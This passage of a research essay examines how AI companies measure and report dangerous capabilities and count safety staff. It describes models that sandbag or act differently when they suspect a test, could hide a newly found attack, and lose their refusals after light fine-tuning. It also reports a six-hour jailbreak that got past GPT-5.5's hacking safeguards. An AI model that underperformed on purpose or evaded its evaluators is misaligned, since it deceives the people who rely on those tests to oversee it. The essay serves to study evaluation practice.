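Outsiders would need to know why a company chose the lower number to prove biased reporting. The best evidence would be an internal record showing that staff had a score of 58 but published 42 to avoid a safeguard, or that they stopped a test early because the score was rising. No such record is public. Anthropic has reworded thresholds as its models approached them, but that changes the threshold rather than the score.

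Haste is a more ordinary cause of low scores, and Anthropic blamed it for some of the problems in its early testing. Outside testers also have little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, assessed versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, about two weeks before the launch. Those versions differed slightly from the one OpenAI released.

Some tests also stop because computing costs money. The UK AI Security Institute limited each attempt at its simulated networks to 100 million tokens and found that GPT-5.5 was still improving as it approached the limit. An attacker with more money might therefore get further. On the 32-step corporate network, OpenAI reports one success in ten attempts, whereas the institute counted two. A difference of one success in so few attempts means little, but it could look large in a headline.

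These causes do not rule out bias, because incentives can also influence how much time a company allows for testing. A manager who wants a low score can get one without asking for it, by giving the evaluation team a week and accepting the first result below the threshold. Outsiders could not distinguish this from ordinary time pressure, and the people involved might not be able to either.

OpenAI describes its GPT-5.5 scores as a lower bound. It tried different prompts and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It lists more fine-tuning, meaning extra training for a task, among the things that might bring out more capability. OpenAI had already done such training on gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download.

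The lighter approach makes some sense for GPT-5.5, because people who can use it only through OpenAI's service cannot retrain it freely, whereas a thief who had the weights could. A score from prompting and tools may therefore be good enough for deciding how to release a model but too low for deciding how well to guard its weights.

### Results without reasons

A reader also has to know what score would change the company's decision. In 2025, critics complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were publishing strong results and then declaring their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

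OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Its o3 model came close to the top score on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI did not explain why these results fell short of its threshold. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on three simulated networks, but did not say how many the model completed.

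OpenAI has since become more specific about which results would cause concern. In one test, GPT-5.5 had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, and OpenAI set the level of concern at 50 per cent correct. In another, the model designed DNA sequences in competition with a freely available program, and the level was an 80 per cent win rate. GPT-5.5 fell well short of both. Critics can now dispute whether OpenAI chose the right levels.

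Anthropic's biology decision on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 is harder to check. Specialists worked with the model on difficult research problems, and graders estimated that the results would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was below its upper threshold for biology.

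In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with this conclusion but asks what higher number would have changed it. He describes the process as collecting a lot of data and then going by "vibes", though he thinks this usually leads to good decisions. A company that works this way has little reason to distort a score, because it can report every result accurately and still decide that the model falls short.

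### Scores before and after safeguards

A model can also have two very different scores because one version refuses dangerous requests and the other does not. The score without safeguards indicates what someone who stole the model or got past its safeguards could do, while the score with safeguards indicates what an ordinary user could do. In the invented example, a model that solves 58 hacking tasks might solve only five after being trained to refuse the rest, although it would still have the ability to solve all 58.

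Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish test results both with and without safeguards. They found that OpenAI had done so for o1, whereas Google had reported Gemini 1.5's results only with safeguards. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term, and had not reported how well the finished models refused.

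The researchers then tested four models themselves. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons. The models almost never refused these, so the scores were a reasonable guide to what the models knew. To test the safeguards, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, and a filter picked out the 39 that were clearly dangerous. A second AI system judged whether each model had complied.

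| Model | Correct multiple-choice answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 showed about the same level of knowledge, but GPT-4o was several times as likely to help. The first column alone would not reveal that difference, and a reader who saw only the second would group o1 with two models that showed much less knowledge.

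Bowen and colleagues argue that if 60 per cent correct is too dangerous, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, and OpenAI could offer o1 through its own service but should concentrate on protecting the weights. If anything up to 80 per cent is acceptable, all four models might be suitable for release, though GPT-4o's weak refusals would still be a bad sign for later models. They call their cut-offs arbitrary in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the study. The set of 39 requests is also small, and all four models are now very old.

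An additional experiment with Meta's Llama models supports the distinction. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. Afterwards, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 refused 8 per cent of the dangerous chemistry requests, down from 46 per cent, while its multiple-choice score stayed at 64 per cent. The safeguards had hidden the knowledge without removing it, and a little training was enough to make it accessible again.

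By 2026, outside testers often had model versions with fewer safeguards, but refusals could still interfere with their tests. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. In one test, the model itself still refused so many requests that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions about its ability.

The score with safeguards can quickly go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute spent six hours developing a single method that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration error prevented the institute from checking the final version. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked all the serious attacks its other outside testers had found and verified.

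### Models that suspect a test

Even a company with no wish to influence the score may get a misleading one if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

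Anthropic's own figure for the model, 43 per cent, measures something narrower. Investigators looked inside the model for signs that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected something it chose to do. The figures were 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. A blog post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic had already listed as a limitation of its analysis that such awareness might be more common than it believes.

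Both figures come from tests of how the model behaves, which are easier to spoil than tests of what it can do. A model that detects signs of an honesty test can pass by being honest until the test ends. Detecting a test doesn't make a model able to solve a hard hacking task, but it could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that sandbagged on dangerous-capability tests and worked normally for customers would produce the same scores as a dishonest company, low in the system card and high in the launch post.

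Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In one test the model had an incentive to score below 50 per cent, but it scored 99.6 per cent. It was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag in any of Apollo's sandbagging tests. However, in 52 per cent of the samples where it had a reason to underperform, the model showed clear signs of treating the task as a possible test, and it sometimes named the kind of test correctly. It may have performed at its full ability partly because it detected what Apollo was testing for.

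Testers can look for sandbagging in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. GPT-5.5 seems to have little ability to disguise its reasoning. OpenAI reports that when users told the model to change how it wrote its reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words, it succeeded in only 0.2 per cent of very long passages. Testers can also fine-tune a model on successful examples so that it shows what it can do, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only for skills that people can already demonstrate. A model that had discovered a new kind of attack could keep the attack hidden, because nobody would have examples to train the model on.

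### How selling a model can improve the test

Commercial use of a result can also improve the measurement. A company that sells a model for security work has a strong incentive to find the prompts and tools that make it good at hacking, and its evaluation team can use the same ones. Since weak elicitation is the best-documented fault in these tests, a team that shares methods with product engineers may well measure the model's abilities more accurately than one that works alone on a small budget.

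In OpenAI's most demanding hacking test of GPT-5.5, the model searched for unknown flaws in browsers and other well-defended software for days at a time, following many leads in parallel while a separate system checked its findings. It produced credible leads but no complete attack, mainly because it was bad at judging which leads deserved more work. OpenAI used the result to argue that the model was below the "Critical" level, so it had a safety reason for the expense. But security companies would pay for the same search, and a test on this scale is easier to justify if it also helps develop a product.

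This benefit depends on the evaluation team getting the best methods. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that some headline results relied on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use. It found similar practices across the industry, and concluded that Anthropic disclosed more about its comparisons than OpenAI and Google did. A company that uses its best set-up for the scores it advertises should also use it for the scores it compares with a threshold.

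When a developer publishes a result, people who would like to prove it wrong can check it. METR got a higher score from an old Claude model than Anthropic had, which showed how weak Anthropic's elicitation had been. Google's researchers showed the same weakness in Meta's hacking test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also checked a developer's claim, but supported it.

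But companies still decide who gets to check a model before its release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 in advance. The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 two months later. A company that can refuse one test and permit the next has some control over which of its claims outsiders examine in time to affect a launch.

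Both advantages are weaker in biology than in hacking. Drug companies will pay for a model that designs proteins, but no legitimate customer wants to know how well it can help a novice make a known virus, so the model's developer has no commercial reason to elicit that ability well. The developer also cannot publish the most dangerous questions and answers for others to check. A customer or rival who gets better results may reveal that the developer underestimated a model's hacking ability, but an underestimate of its help with weapons could go unnoticed until somebody misused the model.

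## How are safety staff counted, and where do evaluation teams fall?

Public estimates of how many people work on safety at OpenAI range from 15 to about 200. These estimates probably use different definitions of safety staff, and there is no sign that either definition specifies whether OpenAI's own evaluators count. How much that matters depends on the size of the evaluation teams, and the companies say very little about that.

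### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

The best-documented team is Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which had about 15 researchers in September 2025, according to *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025). Its leader, Logan Graham, helped found it in 2022, and its members include a bioengineering expert and three physicists. The team runs thousands of tests of Claude models' abilities in areas such as biology, hacking and autonomous action. Its assessments led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards.

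The team also does other work. Its blog has covered a nuclear project with the US Department of Energy and an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine business. In the nuclear project, Anthropic and the government first tested whether the models would reveal sensitive nuclear information, then built a tool that flags dangerous conversations on the subject. Only the test was an evaluation, since the tool is a safeguard. Fifteen researchers may therefore amount to fewer than 15 full-time equivalents of evaluation. One full-time equivalent is one person's whole working time, or the same amount spread over several people.

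In 2025 the team was part of Anthropic's policy division under Jack Clark, who called this a "very intentional decision". Anthropic's other safety and security teams reported to its technical leaders. These included the safeguards team, which works on getting Claude to recognise and refuse harmful requests.

The Frontier Red Team also had an explicit duty to publicise its findings. Goldman found no such duty at other AI companies. In August 2025 the team started its own blog, and one of its researchers told the DEF CON hackers' convention that Claude had beaten many human competitors in hacking contests. Jen Weedon, who researches red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that a team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives. Weedon said Anthropic was treating catastrophic risks as political and reputational problems, as well as technical ones, by putting the team under policy.

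The team's place in the policy division also makes it easy to miscount. Counting only Anthropic's technical safety teams would leave it out, and counting the whole policy division as safety staff would include both the team and people who deal with legislators.

In March 2026 the team moved into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, which Clark also leads. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) lists two other teams in the unit: Societal Impacts, which studies how people use Claude, and Economic Research, which studies AI's effects on the economy. The Public Policy team, which drafts proposals for lawmakers, has a separate head.

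Anthropic said it would expand the institute, and its first recruits included an economics professor, Anton Korinek. The institute could therefore grow a lot without adding evaluators. The estimate of 15 for the Frontier Red Team is more than a year old, and there seems to be no later public figure.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible both for assessing whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and for designing ways to contain them. Anthropic largely kept these two jobs separate. Anyone who counted the whole Preparedness team as evaluators would therefore include people who design safeguards.

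In February 2026 OpenAI hired someone from Anthropic for a safety job with an advertised salary of $555,000, according to *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg story. The recruit was almost certainly Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic that month and led Preparedness. The salary suggests that OpenAI considered the job important, but it doesn't show how many people worked under Scandinaro.

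OpenAI reorganised its safety staff in July. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in a job that covered alignment, reward systems and dangerous-capability evaluations. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice-president of research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

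The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, but the two accounts largely agree about the new arrangement, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Separate senior staff now lead the work on biology and on hacking, within existing teams. OpenAI added that its leaders for biology, hacking and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

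The dispute is therefore mostly about whether this is still a team. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, gives much the same account but also relies on the Financial Times, so it is not separate confirmation. IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, adds that Scandinaro would now study the effects of AI that improves itself.

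Nobody appears to have lost a job in the change. Counting staff by team name could have shown the loss of OpenAI's whole evaluation team that summer, even though counting by the work people do might have shown no change. None of these accounts gives the team's size before or after, so neither method could have produced a figure from them.

There is no comparable public account of how many evaluators Google DeepMind has or whom they report to. It runs its own safety evaluations, and Goldman reports that its red team, like OpenAI's, is closer to technical security and research than Anthropic's is.

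### Olson's count of four companies

The best-known safety headcount comes from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026), Olson wrote that spending on safety roles looked like a rounding error beside the money spent on making AI systems more powerful, and described the staffing figures behind this as "a rough estimate".

Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, reports that Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. It puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If those two figures belong to the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them.

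Mentat also points out that the counting method is undisclosed and that nobody has defined a safety role. Alignment research, red teaming, policy, and trust and safety (dealing with abuse by users) are different jobs, and the 373 could include all of them or only some. There is therefore no way to check whether Olson counted evaluators, even if they are classed as red teamers.

### McAleese's survey of the field

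Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) covers the whole field, including universities and non-profits. McAleese estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and another 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess.

| Company | Technical safety | Governance |
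|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | No entry |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |

McAleese counts evaluation as safety work when outside organizations do it. The technical list has a category for evaluations, with 50 people at the UK AI Security Institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research. Together, these three organizations make up about a sixth of the technical total.

McAleese gives each company a single technical figure, meant to cover teams working full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), but does not define how evaluators inside the companies are counted. The Frontier Red Team might or might not fit that description. The team was in Anthropic's policy division, and Anthropic has no entry under governance, so McAleese either included it in Anthropic's technical figure of 40 or did not count it at all.

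Readers of the survey thought the company figures were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that McAleese had revised the figures for past years upwards since an earlier survey, and suggested that the current figures might be 50 to 100 per cent too low. McAleese replied that the revisions came partly from adding organisations and partly from a simpler way of estimating past staff. He also accepted that the method could miss many people who work on safety only some of the time.

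### Why OpenAI has 15 or 200

The two figures for OpenAI are less than a year apart, so growth explains little of the difference. McAleese estimated that the technical field grows by 21 per cent a year, which would turn 15 people into about 18. Adding the 10 governance staff gives 28, and doubling that to allow for the suspected undercount gives 56, still far below 200.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from who was counted. McAleese was looking for full-time technical safety researchers, whereas a figure of 200 could include people who build filters, investigate misuse, write policies and run evaluations. Some of the difference may be error, since McAleese was guessing from public information and Olson's method is unknown.

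The gap is smaller at the other companies. McAleese counts 70 technical staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, while Olson's total seems to leave about 170 for them. An undercount, a wider definition and some hiring could together explain the difference. Comparing companies is riskier than using either total, because OpenAI has the fewest safety staff of the three in McAleese's survey and apparently the most in Olson's.

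### How much do the evaluators change the share?

Using Olson's reported total and a workforce of 11,000, the effect of moving evaluators in or out is simple to work out.

| Treatment of evaluators | Safety staff | Share of workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Total as reported | 373 | 3.4% |
| Add 15, if Olson left out the Frontier Red Team | 388 | 3.5% |
| Remove 15, if Olson included it | 358 | 3.3% |
| Remove 100 (hypothetical) | 273 | 2.5% |

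Anthropic's team had 15 people in September 2025. The figure of 100 for all four companies together is invented, and nobody has published a real one.

Removing the Frontier Red Team hardly changes the overall share. The total workforce is given only as "more than 11,000", and if it were 11,500, the 373 safety staff would make up roughly 3.2 per cent, about the same share as without the team. Removing 100 evaluators would matter more, since they would be over a quarter of the safety staff. But the companies could lower the share just as far by hiring 4,000 salespeople and engineers and no safety staff. This is realistic, since Mentat notes that OpenAI reportedly planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026.

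Including or excluding the 15-person Frontier Red Team could change the count of Anthropic's safety staff by more than a third. Anthropic had about 2,000 employees in February 2026 (Olson, 2026), so McAleese's 40 safety researchers would be 2 per cent of its staff. If the 40 included the team, removing it would leave 25 people, or about 1.3 per cent. If the 40 left it out, adding it would give 55, or about 2.8 per cent. These percentages combine figures from different dates and probably understate Anthropic's safety staff.

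### Counting papers and job advertisements

Two other studies count what companies publish, which avoids having to find out who works where. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Finke used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, and then estimated how the share of safety work at each company had changed over time.

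The share fell at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI, which surprised Finke, given Anthropic's reputation. There was no category for evaluations, so evaluators' work again had no defined place. A paper title about how well a model hacks could reasonably count as safety or as capabilities, and the language model classified each such title from a few words.

The sample is also a poor guide to how researchers spend their time. A commenter on Finke's cross-posted version pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the study had missed. The Frontier Red Team's own blog may have been missing for the same reason. Another commenter objected that companies seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so the safety share of all work can't be inferred from the safety share of published work. Finke, who had already called the link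 between the measurement and the real question dubious, accepted the first point and planned a new version.

Denain and Hutcheson's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Epoch AI, 2026) analysed open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31 per cent of open roles at Anthropic, up from 17 per cent a year earlier, and 28 per cent at OpenAI, up from 18 per cent. Research made up 12 per cent at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI.

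The counts of open roles have no separate category for safety, so evaluators could be under research, policy, engineering or security. OpenAI's 21 open roles in chip design were 3 per cent of its total, which implies roughly 700 open roles, about 50 of them in research. Even a large recruitment drive for evaluators would therefore be a small share of all open roles.

Job advertisements also show whom a company wants to hire rather than whom it employs. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one listing might lead to one hire, ten or none. A team with many vacancies may be large and growing, or may not exist yet. Job titles can mislead too. For example, Anthropic was advertising for people to build realistic settings in which models learn new capabilities, work that may look much like building tests of those capabilities.

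Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* makes a more careful count possible because it includes a daily archive of job postings from Anthropic and OpenAI, but not Google DeepMind. A researcher could search the archive for evaluation roles and note the duties and hiring department for each. That would show how the two companies describe the work and whether demand for it is growing, but not how many evaluators they have.

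### What the companies disclose

The companies have disclosed some facts about their safety staff, but these are hard to turn into a headcount. OpenAI named the subjects its evaluation leaders cover and the person they report to only after the Financial Times reported the end of Preparedness. In November 2026, Anthropic moved 100 or more technical employees to work such as alignment, which is more than twice McAleese's figure for all of Anthropic's technical safety researchers. If they all count as safety staff, Olson's total from March is badly out of date, but Anthropic did not give a starting figure to add them to.

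Outsiders may learn more from share offerings about the size of a company's workforce than about its safety staff. Under US rules, a company that sells shares to the public must describe its workforce, including the number of employees where that is important to investors, but it does not have to give a figure for safety staff. Anthropic filed publicly in October. OpenAI had filed in June, but confidentially (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*), so outsiders could not use that filing to count staff. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose total also covers search and advertising staff.

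Even an accurate list of employees would leave out some of the people who do the testing, because companies use outside specialists and firms for part of it. Goldman mentions a start-up that tested both Claude 4 and GPT-5, whose staff would not appear in Anthropic's or OpenAI's headcount. A company could therefore expand or cut its outside testing without changing its safety headcount.

Outsiders also cannot see how employees divide their time. An evaluator may spend one week testing for dangerous capabilities and the next helping with a launch, and a product engineer may build the tools the test needs. Counting full-time equivalents would require timesheets, or at least an honest estimate from each team, and a rule for counting work that serves both safety and sales. An outsider could get this information under a confidentiality agreement. METR saw some staffing data while studying research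 speed at Anthropic, but it was not counting safety staff.

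## Is an evaluation team still safety staff if its results also sell the product?

An evaluation team that helps sell a model is still doing safety work if its results can change what the company or anyone outside it does about the model's dangers. Deciding how many of its members to count as safety staff is harder, because the company would want some of the same work for its customers even if it had no interest in safety.

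People usually classify work as safety by its subject, its purpose, or whether it improves safety more than it advances capabilities. An evaluation team's work nearly always qualifies by subject, and there is a good case that it qualifies by purpose. Whether it improves safety more than it advances capabilities varies from one evaluation to the next.

### What the work is about

If staff are classified by the subject they work on, evaluators are safety staff at every company that has them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the assessment of dangerous capabilities among its topics. So does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which adds that better evaluations may be critical within several months. Google DeepMind treats these evaluations as part of its technical safety plan in *An Approach to Technical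 AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

The subject test is easy to apply, since it needs only a job description or a title. Finke's study of company publications, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, applied a version of it to titles alone. But the test is too broad, because a sales engineer who runs a hacking test to impress a bank is working on the same subject as an evaluator who runs it to decide whether the model needs a filter.

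In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe a related problem that they call "safety by association". People often treat research as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, even when the same paper would pass for ordinary capabilities research if it had a different framing and different authors.

Labeling a test "safety" is not much help either, because the label gives little information about what the test measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank AI models. Benchmarks with the same capability label mostly ranked the models in a similar order, but those with the same safety label, such as refusal or bias, often gave rankings that were only weakly related. The study does not attribute this to bad design, because a concept like bias may have several separate parts.

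### What the work is for

Jack Clark, whose policy division included Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in 2025, told Goldman that the team's purpose was to give everyone better information about the risks of powerful AI and to encourage other people to work on them. He expected this to lead eventually to a "far larger market for AI systems than exists today", but said that "the primary motivating purpose is for generating safety insights rather than product ones".

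On that account, the team still counts as safety staff. Clark admits the commercial benefit and ranks it second, which is easier to believe than a denial would be. But he co-founded Anthropic, and outsiders can't check which purpose mattered more when the company set the team's budget.

Jen Weedon of Columbia University thought that having the team in its policy division probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington. She said it showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer and defence-technology executive, told Goldman that companies which put safety and transparency first help shape the rules, and that trust determines who gets the most valuable deployments.

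None of this contradicts Clark, because a team can exist mainly for safety and still be useful to the company's lobbyists. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, would judge Anthropic's seriousness by whether it put its business interests second to legitimate national-security concerns that its policy team raised. He said in 2025 that nobody could know yet, partly because the company might have different leaders when such a conflict arose. Anthropic has since chosen to keep Claude Mythos Preview off general sale and to delay a training run, and both decisions count in its favour.

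The purpose test is hard to apply when safety and commerce belong to the same plan. In his November essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic uses "market-like forces" to spread responsible practices. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that these companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. On this theory, a careful evaluation that wins customers is good for safety, because rivals will want to copy it.

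By that reasoning, almost any work could count as safety work. Amodei also writes that the race works better for the company in the lead, so one could argue that the sales staff who keep Anthropic in the lead are serving safety too. The purpose test is useful only if it is applied to what a particular task is for, rather than to what the company ultimately hopes to achieve.

### Whether it helps safety more than capabilities

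Ren and colleagues wanted to settle such arguments by measurement. By their standard, work counts as safety research if it improves a model's safety more than its other properties. They worried about safetywashing, which is presenting an ordinary gain in ability as a gain in safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to give each model a single capabilities score, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other.

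| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | The model gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | The model resists tricks for getting round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| WMDP, biology questions | The model lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

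Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capabilities. A company could improve its scores on many of them by training a larger model, and then announce progress on safety.

WMDP, the benchmark closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation, gave the opposite result. It consists of questions about biology, chemistry and hacking, and the researchers reversed the scores so that a model scores higher when it answers fewer questions correctly. More capable models scored much lower. A developer couldn't use this test to present a more capable model as a safer one, so Ren and colleagues concluded that such benchmarks are not prone to safetywashing.

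This clears evaluators of safetywashing, but they could still be helping to advertise capabilities. Without the reversal, the correlation for biology is plus 87.5 per cent, higher than for MT-Bench. A test of dangerous knowledge was therefore also a very good test of general ability, at least for the models of 2024, and a company can advertise a high score as a sign of strength. The study also classified benchmarks rather than the people who run them, and measuring a model doesn't make it safer or more capable until somebody uses the result.

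*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a later audit of safety tests for AI agents, found a looser connection between safety and capability. Models from different organisations had similar scores on general knowledge and science but different safety scores. Within organisations, the correlation between capability and safety averaged close to zero. This suggests that a developer's choices affect safety separately from the model's capability. But the audit covered misaligned behaviour and resistance to jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how dangerous-capability evaluations affect safety.

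### Could evaluation research speed up AI?

METR (2026), in notes on the limits of its own tests, points out that any task a computer can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning. A training team could therefore use an evaluator's hundred realistic, automatically scored hacking tasks as exercises for a model. But developers already train their models extensively on such tasks, and METR says it is hard to make tasks more realistic than the developers' own. That probably limits how much an evaluation team can add to the training.

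Evaluators and product teams are interested in the same skills. *How to game the METR plot* examined the METR tasks that take people 1.5 to 3.5 hours and found that most involve hacking or machine-learning engineering. OpenAI has openly tried to improve its Codex coding models in both areas. The post does not say that developers do this to look good on METR's chart, since they probably have other reasons.

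Some people in the field doubt that such tests are safety work. In *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain*, a sceptic observes that anyone building an AI to do machine-learning research would value a benchmark that shows where it can improve. The 2025 Singapore Consensus does accept testing for dangerous capabilities as safety research, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

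Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that the benefits of this research far outweigh the harm. He had encouraged the founding of the group that became METR, so he was not a neutral judge. He thought that developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and that governments respond to dangerous capabilities when they know about them. He also thought published results would do little to speed up the people pushing hardest for faster progress, because they already have a good idea of what the models can do. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times the harm from acceleration.

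*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* takes the stricter view that if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that AI leads to catastrophe, speeding it up should require much stronger evidence than people usually offer.

Christiano's estimate is also three years old. He thought time would become more valuable as AI grew more powerful, so any acceleration should do more harm now than in 2023. But knowing what the models can do probably matters more now too.

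No study seems to measure how much evaluation research speeds up AI, but its use for safety is easier to document. *Capability evaluations are not on track* reports that developers have already used several benchmarks funded by Coefficient Giving, its publisher, to test frontier models before release. Applying the three tests to particular tasks therefore involves some judgement.

| Task | Subject | Purpose | Effect |
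|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a novice could make a known virus with the model's help | Safety | Safety | Mostly safety, since few customers want this ability |
| Testing hacking ability for a release decision and a launch post | Safety | Both | Safety, if the result can change the safeguards |
| Building research tasks that a computer can grade | Safety | Safety | Uncertain, because a training team could use them |
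| Repeating a hacking test to impress a customer | Safety | Commercial | Little effect on safety |

The tests give the same answer for the virus task but not for most of the others. A team that does all four tasks can't be entirely safety staff or entirely commercial staff.

### Dividing a team of fifteen

Accountants have a similar problem when one factory makes two products. They can separate the costs that belong to only one product, but there is no single correct way to divide the cost of the building.

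In an invented example, an evaluation team has the equivalent of 15 full-time staff. Five (S) do work needed only for safety, such as running biology trials and writing the internal report on thresholds. Three (M) do work needed only for commercial use, such as preparing demonstrations for customers. The other seven (J, for joint work) build and run the hacking tests, which the company needs both to choose its safeguards and to show customers what the model can do.

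One way to measure the cost of safety is to count the people the company could do without if it stopped caring about safety but continued to sell the model. It now employs S + M + J = 5 + 3 + 7 = 15 people and would still need M + J = 10 of them for commercial purposes, so the avoidable cost of safety is S = 5 people.

Another way to count safety staff is to ask how many people the company would need for safety work alone. If it stopped using the results commercially, it would not need the three people who prepare demonstrations, but somebody would still have to build and run the hacking tests. It would therefore need S + J = 5 + 7 = 12 people.

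| Method | Safety | Commercial use | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable cost | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Each use standing alone | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Joint work divided equally | 8.5 | 6.5 | 15 |

The avoidable-cost method leaves the seven people who do joint work out of both the safety and product counts, while the stand-alone method includes them in both. Dividing them equally between the two counts gives the right total, but the split is only a convention, because safety and product each need the whole hacking test.

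Suppose marketing staff start quoting results from a test that two people had been running only for safety. Those two move from S to J, so S falls to 3 and J rises to 9. The avoidable cost of safety drops from 5 to 3, because the company would now keep these two people for commercial reasons. The stand-alone figure stays at 3 + 9 = 12. The evaluators are doing the same work, and it is as necessary for safety as before.

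Reuse alone therefore does not reduce the 12. The figure would fall if there were less safety work to do, for example because an outside institute took over some of the tests, or if evaluators dropped safety tasks to prepare demonstrations. If the sales staff want a larger hacking test than the safety decision requires, the extra work belongs in M.

The figure of 5 reflects how much extra the company spends because of safety, and the figure of 12 reflects how much safety work it can do. Critics who treat a safety headcount as a measure of sacrifice need the lower figure, but published counts usually seem more like the higher one.

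### What if no result could change a decision?

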